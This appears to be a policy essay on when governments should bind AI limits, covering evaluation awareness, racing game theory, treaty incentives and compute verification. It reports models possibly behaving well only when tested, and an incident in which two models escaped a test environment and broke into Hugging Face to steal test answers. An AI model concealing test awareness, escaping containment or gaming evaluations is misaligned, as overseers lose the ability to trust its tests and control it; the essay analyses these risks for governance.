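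A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96 percent doesn't show that the results were wrong. Anthropic's investigators took a more direct measure by examining the model's internal workings for signs that awareness had influenced what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found such a link in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to discount a good result.

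The worst possibility is a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such a model might appear harmless in testing but act differently in use. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test, so the problem may become harder to detect as it becomes more serious.

This problem affects hacking tests less. A model that breaks into Zero Energy is able to do so, whatever it inferred about its surroundings. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have lacked the skill, received poor instructions or held back.

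The difference matters for the decision because q has so far combined two chances. The loss from waiting depends on the chance of detecting danger if AI is dangerous, while the loss from binding depends on the chance of establishing safety if AI is safe. Suppose the chance of establishing safety stays at 0.5, so that binding loses 17.6. For a danger such as hacking, tests might have a 0.8 chance of detecting the problem, in which case waiting loses 14.6 and is better. For misbehaviour that a model can conceal, the chance of detection might be only 0.2. Waiting then loses 19.4, and binding is better.

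AI companies also have some evidence before governments see it. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI each had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. AISI tests some models before release, but a government without such access learns about a danger months after the company does. In the earlier example with one useful year, a six-month delay in sharing evidence would cut the chance of acting in time from 21 percent to 11 percent. One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

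### Learning that misleads

In Arrow and Fisher's theory, more information never makes a planner worse off, because the planner knows how reliable the information is. Real governments can misjudge its reliability. *Negative learning* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster, 2008) describes how new information can move scientific beliefs away from the right answer. In the paper's simulations of climate policy, this could cause bad decisions and large losses.

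The ozone layer is one of their cases. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that they would eventually remove about 16 percent of the ozone. As chemists refined their measurements, the estimate fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984. The next year British scientists reported a deep hole that had been opening over Antarctica each spring. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, so better data about the reactions they included had made scientists more confident in a wrong answer.

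AI tests could mislead governments in the same way. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and believes its tests catch 80 percent of dangerous systems. If the system passes, the government should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. But if the tests actually catch only 30 percent, because models recognise when they are being tested, the right estimate is about 15 percent. The system did pass, but the government would be far too confident that it is safe.

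Such mistakes reduce the value of the testing programme. Suppose its tests are conclusive in 80 percent of cases, but a quarter of the dangerous systems with conclusive results wrongly pass. The loss from waiting would then be 16.2, and the programme would be worth 0.8 instead of 2.4. If three-eighths wrongly passed, the programme would be worth nothing. Governments can reduce this risk by funding teams that use different methods and by planting dangerous behaviour in a model to see whether the tests detect it. A second team that repeats the first team's test adds little, since it would probably make the same mistake.

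### Evidence that arrives only as harm

For some dangers, the decisive evidence is the damage itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society becomes certain that the technology is dangerous only when the disaster strikes, and by then some sectors can't switch back. In Gans's model, a planner may learn by enduring a period of harm. That can be acceptable if the harm is small and the planner can stop it. For example, a company can withdraw a faulty hiring tool, and a court can compensate the people it harmed.

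Waiting for clear evidence is a bad choice if the first such evidence could be a deadly epidemic or a lasting loss of control. The chance of decisive evidence arriving in time for such a danger may be close to zero. With q at zero, waiting loses 21.0 and binding loses 19.2, so with these numbers the prospect of learning gives no reason to wait. A government that thinks the danger is much lower could still reasonably refuse to bind, but its reason would be that estimate rather than anything it expected to learn.

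Smaller accidents may give some warning. No attack succeeded in AISI's July incident, but it showed how a model might attack a stranger's software, and AISI published a report others could learn from. Governments can collect more such evidence by requiring companies to report near misses as well as injuries. But near misses help only with dangers that first appear on a small scale. If a model behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, there would be no earlier near misses to report.

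## Allow for rival states

The bind-or-wait calculation treats governments as a single decision-maker that can delay a choice without losing it. But the United States and China decide separately, and either may act while the other waits. While governments put off a treaty to wait for evidence, companies in both countries keep building more capable systems, partly because each side expects the other to.

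Rivalry can make either binding now or waiting a worse choice. If the race makes a later rule so hard to impose that f reaches 0.9, binding now becomes the better choice, as the earlier calculation showed. But a rival may also sign and then cheat. If cheating would make the rule useless, binding now stays the better choice only while the chance of cheating is below about 12 percent.

### How pre-emption destroys the value of waiting

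*Pre-emption* means acting early so that a rival can't act first. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0. Investing at once is worth 1 and waiting to learn which return it will be is worth 1.35, so a firm with no rivals should wait.

Suppose a rival has probability h of taking the project while the firm waits. Waiting is then worth 1.35(1 − h), or about 1.22 when h is 10 percent. If h is above 26 percent, the firm should invest immediately.

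The rival faces the same choice, so h depends on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose only one of them can have the project, and a coin toss decides if both try in the same period. The firm's average payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival invests now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.675 | 0 |
| Firm invests now | 1 | 0.5 |

Each firm does better by investing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest and expect 0.5 each, although they would have expected 0.675 each if both had waited. The news is as useful as before, but neither firm can count on still having the project when the news arrives.

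The result depends on the slower firm getting nothing. If it received 40 percent of the first mover's gain, moving first would earn 0.6, less than 0.675. Each firm would then do what it expected the other to do, whether that was waiting or investing.

Rivals don't always rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes an earlier model by Helen Weeds in which two firms both hold back before racing if uncertainty is high enough.

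### Tan's "suicide region"

In Tan's own model, two equal sides race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people can. Deployment costs the first mover I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

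Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

With I = 8, π = 0.8, D = 100, V = 20 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20. Each side would rather lead, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. The disaster harms both equally, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following.

With these numbers, leading beats following once V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 35. Tan calls the range between these thresholds, where the two sides race at an expected loss, the "suicide region". Raising D from 100 to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 10 but moves the upper one to 260, so a worse disaster widens the region. With D at 100, a planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until V reached 60.

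The comparison leaves out the case where nobody deploys and both sides get 0. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to keep accelerating. If a side knew that its rival would hold back, it would compare −12 from deploying with 0 from waiting, and hold back too. So throughout the suicide region, it can be stable for both sides to rush and also for both to wait. A larger D can't deter a side that is sure its rival will deploy, but it widens the range in which an agreement to wait is worth keeping. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in 2025, which Tan attributes to the fact that they studied the choice before the race begins. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good reason when neither side can tell whether the other has paused, but a weaker one when both can.

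Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little by itself to bring governments together, although many people expect it to. It would mainly raise estimates of D. It might also lower estimates of π, which do affect the race. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which the sides start to rush would rise from 10 to 20. The value that would justify deployment would rise much further, from 35 to 170.

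A warning could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each side gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. With D at 100, that difference adds 10 to the value of going first, which is enough to justify deploying a system that has no other value. With D at 200, it adds 20.

Tan suggests making the developer post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To delay deployment until V reaches 60, Tan's formula requires a deposit of twice D, or 200. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but any deposit would help. The required deposit is probably too high, because the formula multiplies it by the 20 percent chance of disaster, whereas an uncertified developer would lose it whether or not a disaster followed. Without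 that multiplication, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect. The harder problem is who could collect the deposit from the United States or China, and a government that expected lasting dominance might gladly pay.

### "Racing to Ruin"

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about stopping. They begin with Davos in January 2026, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. Their model has two firms, which could also stand for states. Each advances at the same speed until it stops for good. The risk comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

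If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop and leave it with a lead. A firm that stops there knows that its rival, now alone, will want to stop too. The race also has a floor, the point at which a firm with no serious competitor would stop.

In *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger lowers both the ceiling and the floor, but in Tan's model it doesn't affect when the sides start to rush. The models differ because Tan's follower suffers the disaster whatever it does, while a firm in *Racing to Ruin* can stop, let its rival see that it has stopped, and expect the rival to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh don't model liability or warning incidents, but in their main model an incident that raised both firms' estimates of the danger should make them stop sooner.

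Slow detection and mistrust weaken this result. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Mistrust weakens it more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With the paper's illustrative numbers and an average detection delay of two time units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is less than 5 percent.

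Faster detection can make things worse at first, because it gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Verification therefore has to be fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

The ceiling also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a state can restart a paused programme. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, threats to do so might support either a longer race or an earlier stop. The model's reassuring result about danger does not hold if the risk persists after everyone stops. Firms' restraint then depends on how fast the risk is growing, so a high but steady risk gives them no reason to stop.

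### How much depends on the prize

Tan's result holds even if the winner shares a fair amount of the value. If the follower gets 20 percent, the suicide region runs from about 17 to 44 instead of from 10 to 35. The region disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 42 percent, or 49 percent if D is 1,000. Tan proposes a "windfall clause", a treaty promise to share the gains from AGI, but a government would have to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would still honour it.

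The prize matters more directly in *Racing to Ruin*. In one example, γ measures how much a technical lead increases a firm's share of the market. When the danger is moderate, firms that always split the market evenly (γ = 0) stop after about 1 time unit. At γ = 1, they stop between 1.9 and 3.5. Doubling the danger lowers the upper end of that range from 3.5 to 1.7.

Nobody knows how much of the benefit of AGI would go to the first country to build it. Open models have recently matched the best public closed models within months, which suggests that a country that came second would still get much of the benefit. AI that designs its own successors could change this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, identifies the central question as whether fully automated AI research would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have effects that build up gradually. Even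 a government that doubts a decisive lead is possible may race if it thinks its rival expects one.

### The veil of uncertainty

States may find it easier to agree while they don't know which of them a rule will favour. A government that can't tell whether it will end up ahead or behind has reason to want terms it could accept either way. The political scientist Oran Young made this argument about international institutions in 1989, borrowing the phrase "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Carsten Helm formalised the argument in 1998 and applied it to European negotiations over acid rain.

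A small example shows how learning who is ahead in AI can prevent a treaty. One of two countries is ahead, but neither knows which, and each thinks it has a one-half chance of being the leader. Without a treaty, the country ahead gains 12 and the other loses 6, and each also loses 4 from the danger of an accident. With a treaty to slow down, each country gains 2.

| | Country ahead | Country behind |
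|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 8 | −10 |
| Treaty | 2 | 2 |

Before the two countries learn which is ahead, each expects a payoff of (8 − 10)/2 = −1 without a treaty and 2 with one, so both sign. Once they know, the country ahead refuses, because it gets 8 without the treaty and 2 with it. Together the two countries then get −2 instead of 4, a loss of 6.

A payment can save the treaty by making both countries better off than they would be without one. If the country behind pays the country ahead 7, the country ahead ends with 9 and the country behind with −5. The payment could be market access or technology instead of money.

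Signing early helps only if the treaty still binds both countries after they learn which of them is ahead. If either could leave on three months' notice, the country that found itself ahead would withdraw.

Ignorance doesn't guarantee agreement either, since both countries may think they are ahead. In this example, a country refuses once it thinks its chance of being ahead is above two-thirds. If both estimate 70 percent, neither signs, and neither sees any reason to pay the other.

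### What better information does to a treaty

Economists have studied learning and treaties mainly through pollution. Alistair Ulph and David Maddison, in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Policy Coordination* (1997), found that learning about damage can leave countries worse off if they don't cooperate. A simple version with two similar countries shows how. If damage rises in proportion to total emissions, and the gain from each extra unit of emissions shrinks steadily, then learning changes each country's expected payoff by

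σ²(½ + ρ),

where σ² is the variance of the damage and ρ is the correlation between the two countries' damages. Learning is harmful when ρ is below −½. In that case, one country tends to discover that pollution hardly hurts it, and so pollutes more, just when the other discovers that it is badly exposed.

Economists later modelled which countries would join a treaty if each was free to stay out. In *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2007), Charles Kolstad considered uncertainty that all countries share and found that learning could make the coalition larger or smaller. In *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (2008), Kolstad and Ulph concluded that learning generally lowers the total benefit that a treaty can achieve.

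A larger coalition can do less good. Suppose 20 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 19, and each cut saves every country either 2 or 10, with equal chances. A coalition is stable when it is just large enough for cutting to benefit its members, because if one left, the rest would stop. If nobody learns the true figure, the countries use the average of 6, so four cut pollution and the world gains 404 on average. If they learn it before joining, ten cut when each cut saves 2, but only two when it saves 10. The average coalition grows from four to six, but the average gain falls from 404 to 286 because few countries join when cuts are worth most.

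Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo qualify this pessimism in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (2013). They separate uncertainty about the overall benefits of cutting emissions from uncertainty about who receives them. In their model, countries choose how much to cut, so learning about the overall benefits helps them choose the right amount. Learning who benefits can break up a coalition, as in the veil argument, but well-designed payments between members can offset the harm.

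The same distinction applies to the two countries racing in AI. If they learned that each would lose 12 instead of 4 in an accident, the country ahead would get 0 without a treaty and 2 with one, so it would sign even if it knew it was ahead. Evidence of a shared danger can therefore help countries reach a treaty, even though evidence about who is winning can prevent one. Tests of AI models often provide both kinds of evidence. An advantage of Bessent's plan to share testing methods with China is that the two governments can use the same methods to study the danger without showing each other their scores.

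### What the United States and China believe

States can already see fairly well where they stand in AI. The American government acts as if it leads and intends to keep its lead. The White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points to that title in arguing that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth running. Jacob Helberg, the official behind the Pax Silica declaration, thinks the United States can keep its lead, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

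The future is much less certain. Rhodium Group projected the ratio of American computing power to the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington lets China rent computing power from American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027 and could be anywhere from 5 to 17 by 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. Negotiators might therefore agree more easily on limits for 2030 than for next year.

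Waiting affects each country differently. Under the looser policy, the United States would lose bargaining power after 2027, so it has a reason to negotiate soon. China has a reason to wait if it expects its chip industry to catch up, and a reason to settle early if it fears strict controls or a decisive American breakthrough. Both would also face the danger of racing while they wait.

Some Americans doubt that their country needs a deal to slow down. *America First*, an essay on the newsletter MTS Live, raises the possibility that the United States could pace frontier AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. By Raschka's measure, though, a pause of about three months would have erased the American lead over the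 best Chinese open model if China had kept its pace. Supporters of strict chip controls, according to Rhodium Group, conclude instead that the United States can risk pacing itself only if China slows down too.

### Salib's proposal and the objections to it

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) start from the belief that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal, an exchange they sum up in the subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing". American controls on chips and rented computing power are the obvious means of pressure.

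In the two-country example, the country that is behind gets −10 without a treaty, so it would sign one worth 2 to it. If the treaty instead locked it into second place and was worth −12 to it, it would refuse. A threat that lowered its payoff without a treaty to −14 would lead it to sign, but only if it believed that the pressure would come if it refused and end if it signed.

Such a threat gives the leading country no reason to agree to a deal. If throttling extended America's lead, the American government might find going without a deal even more attractive. Salib's plan therefore works only if that government already wants pacing enough to give up some of its advantage, and Trump has so far rejected calls to slow down.

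The pressure may also be weaker than it looks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. In November the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls only speed up China's efforts to supply itself with chips. If they are right, the threat becomes less effective each time it is used.

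China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that the country controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth mineral supply and has restricted exports of these minerals before. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

Another objection in Washington is that Beijing wouldn't keep its word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to abide by them. The Center for American Progress replies that pacing talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is true of a deal each side would keep for its own reasons, as in the two-country example before anyone knows who is ahead, but less so once one side can gain by cheating undetected.

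The worry in Beijing is that an agreement would preserve American superiority. When an American visitor recently cited Cold War nuclear coordination as a model, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). An open threat of throttling could strengthen that worry, because China would be signing under pressure from the country it fears will use the deal to stay ahead.

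Some analysts would aim lower. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions whether the AI dialogue should resemble an arms control negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that each country can reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does, while talks help both improve safety and learn about each other's practices. This approach avoids the problem of pre-emption for measures that barely weaken a country's position, such as securing model weights against theft, but it can't produce a slowdown that either country would accept only if the other slowed down too.

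## Build verification before the limits are agreed

A country that will slow down only if its rival does too needs a way to check on the rival. *Verification* means the methods one state uses to check that another is keeping to an agreement. For frontier AI, many of these methods are still prototypes or designs, and some would take longer to build than a treaty takes to negotiate. But a government can start developing them before it decides whether it wants a limit.

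### Verification as an option

Spending on verification is like buying an option, because governments pay now so that they can impose a limit later. In the bind-or-wait example, verification reduces f, the chance that governments can no longer impose a needed rule. Cutting f from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the loss from waiting from 17.0 to 13.0, so building verification is worth up to 4.0.

A cut that large is plausible only if missing verification is the main obstacle. Suppose a later rule requires both working verification, which has a 50 percent chance of being ready without early work, and political agreement, which has an 80 percent chance. The chance of having both is 0.4, so f is 0.6. Early work that guaranteed verification was ready would reduce f to 0.2. A programme with an even chance of achieving that would be worth 2.0.

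Governments would usually not use the option. In the example, they impose the limit only if AI is dangerous and decisive evidence arrives, which has a probability of 0.1. The early work changes the outcome in 4 percent of cases, and it is worth 4.0 because each of those cases avoids a loss of 100. A finance ministry that judged the programme each year by whether anyone had used the equipment would probably cancel it.

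Cheaper monitoring can also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's figures, the agreement can last until month 25.5 if the two countries do matching safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

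### The methods, from quickest to slowest

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: ensuring that known data centres obey the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of existing chips. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on known data centres, although finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

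Declarations could begin within months. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers technically feasible, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. An American executive order required reports on large training runs from 2023 until Trump revoked it in January 2025. But declarations show only what a developer chooses to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies gave them. States would also need to agree on how to count compute, for example whether to include what is used to adapt a finished model.

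Registers record who owns advanced chips and where they are. They are practical because few companies make the essential parts: only three make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but a survey limited to large sites located only 15 percent of the total. If factories recorded every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Software could help check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known locations, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network for this would cost less than $1 million over several years.

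Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. They reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is distinctive. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, the sites that matter will become smaller and harder to find.

Inspectors can confirm what is inside a building. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous coverage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which also need little new technology. It is unclear how well these would work against a determined government. States could start now by training inspectors and agreeing on what they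 may see. Agreeing on access could be contentious because a data centre may hold military as well as commercial secrets.

Inspectors can already verify a complete shutdown, the bluntest limit, by checking that a data centre's power is off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. More precise verification methods are valuable because they let harmless work continue. A government that doesn't develop them may later have to choose between a shutdown and no limit.

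Power meters and network monitors can show roughly what a data centre is doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors don't have to examine every chip. The method provides evidence only about data centres that are already known.

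Engineers have started to build verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which attaches network monitors to a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computation to check it. A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. A rack is far smaller than a frontier data centre, and both companies have an interest in the field's growth, but published failures will be more useful to negotiators than the companies' assurances.

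Chips could also measure their own use with a built-in meter that counts operations, or restrict it by requiring a renewable licence to keep running. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years for enough of them to come into use. A programme that started today would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Existing chips have counters, but manufacturers designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

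Ansari argues that these chips need to reveal tampering but don't have to prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar principle when it puts seals on nuclear equipment, since inspectors who find a broken seal know that something is wrong.

The hardest task is to confirm what computation took place without revealing the model or its data. In one approach, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector reruns selected stretches of the training to check whether they lead from one copy to the next. The inspector would have to do this on computers that both sides trust, perhaps in a small, jointly guarded data centre. Another approach uses *confidential computing*, in which a chip runs an agreed test on a secret model and releases only the result. The UN board says recent chips can already do some of this, but probably not securely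 enough to keep out every government.

| Method | Likely time until useful | What has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Months | Common rules for counting compute |
| Registers | One to two years | Recording chips at the factory |
| Inspections | One to two years | Training inspectors; agreeing what they may see |
| Power and network monitoring | Two to four years | Trials in working data centres |
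| Hardware features | Five and a half to eight years | Choosing designs and getting them into new chips |
| Confirming secret computations | Unknown | Jointly trusted computers; attempts to defeat the methods |

The time for hardware features comes from a published estimate, and the others are rough judgements. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least mature. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They argue that credible mechanisms for a global "pause button" already exist, though they accept that some, particularly those involving hardware changes, aren't ready for use.

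None of these methods stops researchers from finding ways to do more with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check restrictions on the research itself. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the compute and the people. Automated research might be easier to inspect because it runs in data centres, but harder because fewer people would know about it and be able to report it.

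Governments don't yet know which rules they will want to check. One pacing rule might let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones, while another might require training to follow an agreed plan. Amodo notes that some verification tools work for several rules and others for only one. Until governments choose a rule, the more general tools are the better investment, since a chip built around the wrong measure would create the kind of lock-in described earlier.

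### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build these tools. It starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

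A copy of the list saved that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

Support from so many senior people is not a formal commitment by their companies, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. OpenAI came close to endorsing the statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the statement a week later in his office's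 *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

The statement followed a serious accident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm this caused but calls the statement's language slightly vague. The statement doesn't say which tools to build, who should pay or what would justify using them. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, because people who disagree about limits can still agree to prepare for them.

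In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Critics of the wider campaign questioned the companies' motives. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, asked why the companies' plan would benefit the frontrunners. On the Israeli news site ynet, קאהאן (2026), in *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף*, accepted that the dangers were real but pointed to the companies' rapid spending, pressure from investors and the chance to hinder competitors, including open models. Suspicion in China went further, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported the accusation that the campaign was a "Cold War tactic".

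These motives may be real, and they are a good reason not to let the leading companies design verification alone, but they don't show that it is a bad investment. China would also have little reason to trust equipment that American companies had designed without its involvement, so joint development matters for technical as well as diplomatic reasons.

### Radical Optionality

Three months before the statement, Winter and Bullock had made a broader case for preparation in *Radical Optionality*. They assume a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to build the capacity to provide it. If governments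 could build that capacity quickly, they could wait and hire the experts later.

They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but require companies to report on their most advanced models and, later, to accept audits. They also want protection for whistleblowers, more government testing, better security for model weights and higher pay for government experts. The reporting can be light. They say one abandoned American rule would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

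Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on verification, and argue that even a 5 percent chance of a useful result would justify the cost. The bind-or-wait example supports funding work that will probably fail, but not spending almost without limit. Early work in that example changes the outcome in 4 percent of cases and is worth 4.0, so a programme that cost more than 4.0 would be a mistake, however important AI is.

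Winter and Bullock's programme covers only part of what a treaty needs. Most of it would help the United States or the EU oversee companies at home, but almost none of it would let either check a data centre in China. They also oppose a treaty that would prohibit frontier development. Still, testing teams, secure ways to share information and officials who understand the technology would be useful to treaty negotiators too.

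The obvious objection is that the strategy suits AI companies, because it would place only "negligible burdens" on them, make taxpayers pay for the preparations and delay rules that might cost the companies money. Bullock openly expects companies to benefit, because a competent government could respond to public demand for regulation with narrower rules. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can support the preparations now and keep campaigning for those rules.

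That reply works if preparation makes later rules more likely, but fails if companies use the preparation to argue against rules they would otherwise have had to accept. A useful test is whether a measure gives the government something it could use against a company's wishes. Mandatory audits do, while a voluntary security standard does so only weakly.

### Monitoring nuclear tests

Governments have at least once built verification before agreeing on a limit. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could record underground explosions from far away, but scientists had trouble telling small ones from earthquakes. The United States had started Project Vela, a research programme on detection, in 1959, and the project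 paid for standard seismometers in dozens of countries.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, proposed by Sweden, to design a way for countries to share seismic data. The group included scientists from both sides of the Cold War and had no authority to negotiate or recommend a ban on nuclear tests.

The group tested its designs in three international trials. In the first, in late 1984, 37 countries exchanged brief readings for two months over the weather services' network. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings of ground movements. The third began in January 1995 and ran continuously, with a prototype data centre near Washington.

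The two superpowers also ran a trial of their own, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They had agreed on the idea in December 1987, and the first explosion took place eight months later. The experiment helped them settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The treaty came into force in 1990.

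Formal talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The negotiators could base the treaty's seismic network on a system that was already running. The treaty's full monitoring system is designed to have 337 stations and laboratories, about nine-tenths of which now operate. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, in October 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when the system was little more than half built.

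Yet the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 left nine missing, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Some senators doubted that the network would catch small tests, but others thought that the United States might need to test its weapons again. India refused to sign because the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm.

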